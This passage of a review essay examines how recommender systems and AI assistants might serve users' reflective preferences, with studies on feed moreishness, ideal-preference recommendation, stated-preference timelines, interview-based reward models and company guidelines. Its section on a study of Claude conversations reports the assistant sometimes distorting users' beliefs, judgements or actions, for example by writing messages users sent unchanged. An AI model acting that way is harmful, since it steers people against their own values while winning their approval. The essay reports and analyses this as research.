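In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one feed. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it loses interest, and always gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q*. The impulsive self takes over with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's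 moreishness. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

*net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

*items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

The first term in each formula covers the time when the reflective self is still interested. The second covers the time when it has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The last row of the table instead shows better content, with *q* raised to 0.875, which holds the reflective self's interest for longer.

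| Content | Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| At the limit | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the third row from the last, since users view eight items in both. If it keeps increasing moreishness, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user. If it increases moreishness any further, she stops coming, because her reflective self decides whether to open the app and can foresee how the visit will go. The platform would see engagement rise and then the user suddenly leave.

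Removing everything moreish would be a mistake too, because gripping content is often good. If *v* starts at 2 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 of moreishness, the net value of a visit peaks at 6 when *p* is 0.5, up from 5 when *p* is zero. It falls to zero when *p* is about 0.9 and visits average nearly 14 items.

The conclusion that longer visits are worse depends on which self's value the model counts. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Rizzo and Whitman would want an argument for it. The model also gives the reflective self preferences only about content and time. It can represent a preference to stop after five videos, but not a wish to be free of the temptation to watch a sixth.

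### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct test in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They distinguish a person's actual preference from her ideal preference, the one she wishes she had. For example, someone may be drawn to sensational political opinion but wish she preferred careful reporting.

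Khambatta and colleagues first had 898 people rate how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. People also said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. The researchers used these read-now and save-for-later answers for 42 of the articles to train models to predict people's actual and ideal preferences for the other ten.

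In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the now-and-later questions about the 42 articles. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten, either the article the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or a random one. Both personalised versions did better than the random one on every measure. The key comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed.

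| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less keen to read what they ideally wanted and enjoyed it less, but thought it did them more good. The researchers registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten came true. They had based the predictions on a pilot with 958 people, so the main experiment is also a check on the pilot's results, though by the same team with the same kind of task.

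The conflict between the two preferences was mild, however. In the training data, the researchers could compare both ratings for people whose two recommendations differed. On a 100-point scale, the ideal article scored 14.8 points higher than the other on how much people ideally wanted to read it, and only 4.4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to read it. Following someone's ideals is easy to justify when they give up so little of what they want now, but the smoker would give up much more.

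The experiment also had everyone read the recommended article, including people who had turned it down. This kept differences between the people who choose each article from skewing the comparison, but an ordinary app can't make anyone read. If a rating of 1 means no benefit, readers felt better off by an average of 2.2 points after the actual-preference article and 2.9 after the ideal-preference one. Multiplying these gains by the shares of people who chose to read gives 1.14 and 1.16 points for each person who saw the recommendation. On this rough calculation, which assumes that people who skip an article gain nothing from what they do instead, the ideal-preference article's lower uptake cancels almost all of its advantage.

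It is also hard to tell whether people benefited from having their own ideals followed or just from better articles. The ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual-preference system was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Most people would agree that the finance tips are more worthwhile. In the training data, the article chosen for each person's ideals scored 68.3 on the ideal scale, but giving everybody the most admired article would have scored 65.1, only 3.2 points lower. Personalising made about twice as much difference to actual preferences, at 6.6 points. An editor with conventional good taste might therefore have done nearly as well as the system that learned each person's ideals.

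Finally, the measure of success is close to the system's target. Someone who says she would ideally read about pensions is likely to say afterwards that doing so made her better off, because she approves of it both times. Nobody checked whether such readers went on to save any money. "Ideally" is also ambiguous, because she could mean that she would read the article if she had a free afternoon, without wishing that any of her desires were different.

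### Guessing from return visits

Few users fill in surveys about their ideals, so Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for signs of users' reflective preferences in behaviour that platforms already record. They reason that people keep returning to what they value, while the pull of something merely tempting soon fades.

They model a user's visits as a Hawkes process, in which each visit temporarily makes another more likely. If *s* is the time since a past visit, that visit adds this much to her current rate of returning:

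*a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)*

Here *a₁* measures how well the content suited her impulses and *a₂* how well it served her longer-term goals. *b₁* and *b₂* set how fast each effect fades, and the method assumes *b₁* is larger. In most simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set *b₁* to 4 and *b₂* to 1. If the unit of time is a day and a visit suited her impulses and goals equally, the impulsive part has four times as much influence as the reflective part immediately afterwards, but a day later the reflective part has five times as much as the impulsive part. Given enough visits, a system can separate the two and rank content by the reflective part alone.

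Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. One is that the platform's choice of what to show her doesn't depend on when she visited before, but real feeds use that kind of information. They tested the method only on simulated users who behaved according to the model. It recovered their preferences well, except when the two effects faded at the same speed. The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits for a single user, which would take about 280 years at ten visits a day. Less might be enough, and a platform could pool data from similar users, but pooling would lose some of the differences between their ideals.

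The assumption about fading is the weak point. A smoker may return to the same tobacconist for thirty years, and a method that treats lasting return as a sign of value would count cigarettes as serving her long-term goals. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, and they expect the method to be right more often than engagement measures on average. That may be true for news and entertainment, but smoking was the most stable of the risky behaviours that Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed, so persistence is least informative where people most often disown what they do. The method could also make the opposite error, undervaluing a dating site because someone who found a spouse there never went back.

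### Asking people what they want to see

A platform could simply ask users what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

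Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those picked by the engagement ranking to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets in the engagement ranking were much angrier, and the ranking as a whole contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Brown's charge that feeds frustrate their users by design seems too broad, because Twitter's ranking matched people's stated preferences about as well as a chronological list did, and did worse mainly on politics.

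Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets she most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, but most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about the same amount towards her opponents. How people felt about the two political camps after reading did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

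Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. One explanation is that people disown favouritism towards their own race or religion but are content to favour their own political party. If so, the stated-preference timeline worked as intended, because it removed what people objected to, and they didn't object to seeing their opponents insulted. Gabriel's complaint about malicious preferences applies here.

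Milli and colleagues reduced the side effect by changing how they broke ties. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent for each tweet, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, instead of at random, the timeline contained far less of that hostility and no longer showed people more of their own side. This seems a sensible design, but the judgement that hostility is bad came from the researchers.

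These findings are exploratory, and the pool of tweets was small. The engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them, so readers who would have welcomed a civil argument from the other side may never have been shown one to approve. Milli and colleagues assembled the third timeline afterwards from people's answers about single tweets, and nobody used it, so the study can't show whether people would be glad of such a feed after a month.

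A feed that showed people only what they asked for would also deprive them of some useful surprises. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women. She couldn't have requested this, because she didn't yet know that she wanted it. Such recommendations can also mislead. In another of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman sees content aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She assumes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim and distances herself from her family.

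Brown therefore wants recommenders that people can control and that explain their recommendations. A system might tell a user that she often engages with posts popular among a certain group and ask whether she would like more of them. This could follow her second-order desires and also help her form them. But she might form them in response to the platform's guess about who she is. Many users also ignore the controls they already have.

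### Turning a conversation into a reward model

An assistant can ask for reasons, which a feed can't easily do. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews one person and turns the interview into a reward model, which scores an AI's behaviour so that training can improve it. Developers usually train a single reward model on many people's judgements, and minority views can get lost.

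In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples on land that it shared with three others and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The procedure had four steps:

1. The system sorted examples of the agent's behaviour into groups and showed the participant a typical one from each. She said whether it was respectful and why.
2. A language model guessed which features she was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed on its own plot, and suggested others that she might consider. She explained why each did or didn't matter to her.
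3. The system found the example that it was least sure how she would judge and asked her about it.
4. A language model received the whole conversation and used it to judge new examples as she would.

The interview took about 16 minutes. Blair and colleagues compared its results with those of a similar system that collected judgements and explanations but left out the reflective exchange. Balanced accuracy was 59% without the exchange and 68% with it, where guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. The estimate of that gain is imprecise, ranging from 4 to 27 points.

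Conversation helped most when people disagreed, as they did about respect. There, a small neural network trained on everyone's pooled answers did no better than chance. People agreed more about the car, and a network trained on 30 of one person's answers reached 79%, well ahead of the interview. But the interview used only six examples, and few people would want to judge 30 crashes before using an assistant.

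Some of the gain may come from having participants judge the test cases after the interview. Several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, so the reflective system was predicting opinions it had helped to form. It also had a transcript of the interview, which the competing system lacked. If participants had also judged some cases beforehand, the researchers could have separated learning someone's view from changing it. A 16-minute discussion that supplies new criteria probably also goes further than Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals would allow.

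The interview was about an agent's conduct, not the participant's own desires, but the same method could be used to ask a smoker when she would want an assistant to refuse her. Her answers would include the reasons and exceptions that a single weight leaves out, such as the cigar with her father. Blair and colleagues found that suggestions alter people's criteria. That effect would matter more here, because the system would be suggesting what she might dislike about herself.

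### What companies tell their assistants to aim for

Two large developers have published rules that touch on the same problem. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its assistant, tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It says that acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to become a better programmer. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

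This is close to what philosophers mean by reflective endorsement, but in most conversations the user doesn't actually reflect. Claude has to predict what she would endorse, usually from a few messages. Anthropic wrote the standard and decides through training how Claude applies it. The user's own view counts directly only if she volunteers it, as the aspiring programmer does. The constitution also uses her genuine interest as a test, and the two tests can give different results. A lonely man might decide after careful thought that he is happy for an assistant to be his only confidant. His reliance passes the test of reflection, but many people would say it was bad for him.

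OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which warns against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Because this guidance names particular harms, the assistant relies less on guessing what the user would approve of. This makes the case of the lonely man clearer. The drawback is that OpenAI has decided in advance which kinds of reliance to worry about, much as Kanwal and Tran chose their limits.

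Neither approach gives much guidance about the smoker at the counter. An assistant that orders her cigarettes isn't flattering or isolating her. It has to decide in a second or two whether she would endorse its help on reflection, and the idealised versions of her disagreed about that.

### Ratings and regrets in real conversations

Anthropic has also looked for signs that its assistant leads people away from their own judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't authentically her own, or act against her values.

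Severe cases were rare. The potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted action in 1 in 6,000. In a sample of this size, that still means more than a thousand conversations with the potential for distorted beliefs and about 250 with the potential for distorted action. Milder forms appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In some of the worrying conversations, Claude judged whether somebody's partner was behaving badly, or wrote complete messages to a partner that the user seemed to send unchanged.

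Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than ordinary ones. When there were signs that a person had gone on to act, approval fell below the usual rate in cases of distorted value judgements or actions, and some people expressed regret. One wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition". But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

These results make it hard to use approval as evidence of endorsement. Approval during the conversation was higher where the risk to the user's judgement was greater. Later approval was more informative about messages people wished they hadn't sent, because by then they could see what had happened. It did not reveal false beliefs, since someone who still believes her neighbours are plotting against her has no reason to regret the conversation that confirmed it. Carroll and colleagues' Alice, who ends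 up eating badly without guilt, would also give her assistant a high rating.

The study's evidence of both approval and regret is incomplete. Giving a thumbs-up is optional, and the users who do may be unusual. Regret is visible only if users come back and mention it, so the study will have missed those who regretted a conversation and never returned. The classifiers also had to assess whether a value was authentically the user's own, usually without information about what the user had valued before the conversation. The true-self studies suggest that human observers' own morals influence such judgements, and a language model trained on human writing could easily have the same bias.

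### The comparison still to be made

The recommender experiments measured how satisfied people were within minutes, and the conversation study measured ratings and some regret. In these studies, no one asked people which of their desires they disowned, had a system act on the answers, and then checked months later how they were doing.

An experimenter could do this with people who want to stop scrolling late at night, which is safer than starting with smokers. She would record how strong the urge is, how much each person wishes to be rid of it, and why. She would then randomly assign people to three groups. The first group's assistant would do whatever they ask at the time, the second's would hold them to their earlier wish, and the third's would offer help with the habit but refuse nothing. She would measure sleep as well as approval. After six months, she would tell people exactly what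 their assistant had done and ask what they thought of their treatment.

Late-night scrolling is still an easy case, because hardly anyone thinks the wish to sleep is the mistaken one. She would also need to study people whose wishes look doubtful from outside, such as the man who is ashamed of reading novels on Sundays, to find out whether people gain from having their second-order desires followed and not just from being steered towards sensible things. If an assistant that found him chores instead left him better rested and happier a year later, that would be much stronger evidence for deferring to him than any number of people feeling better after reading about pensions.
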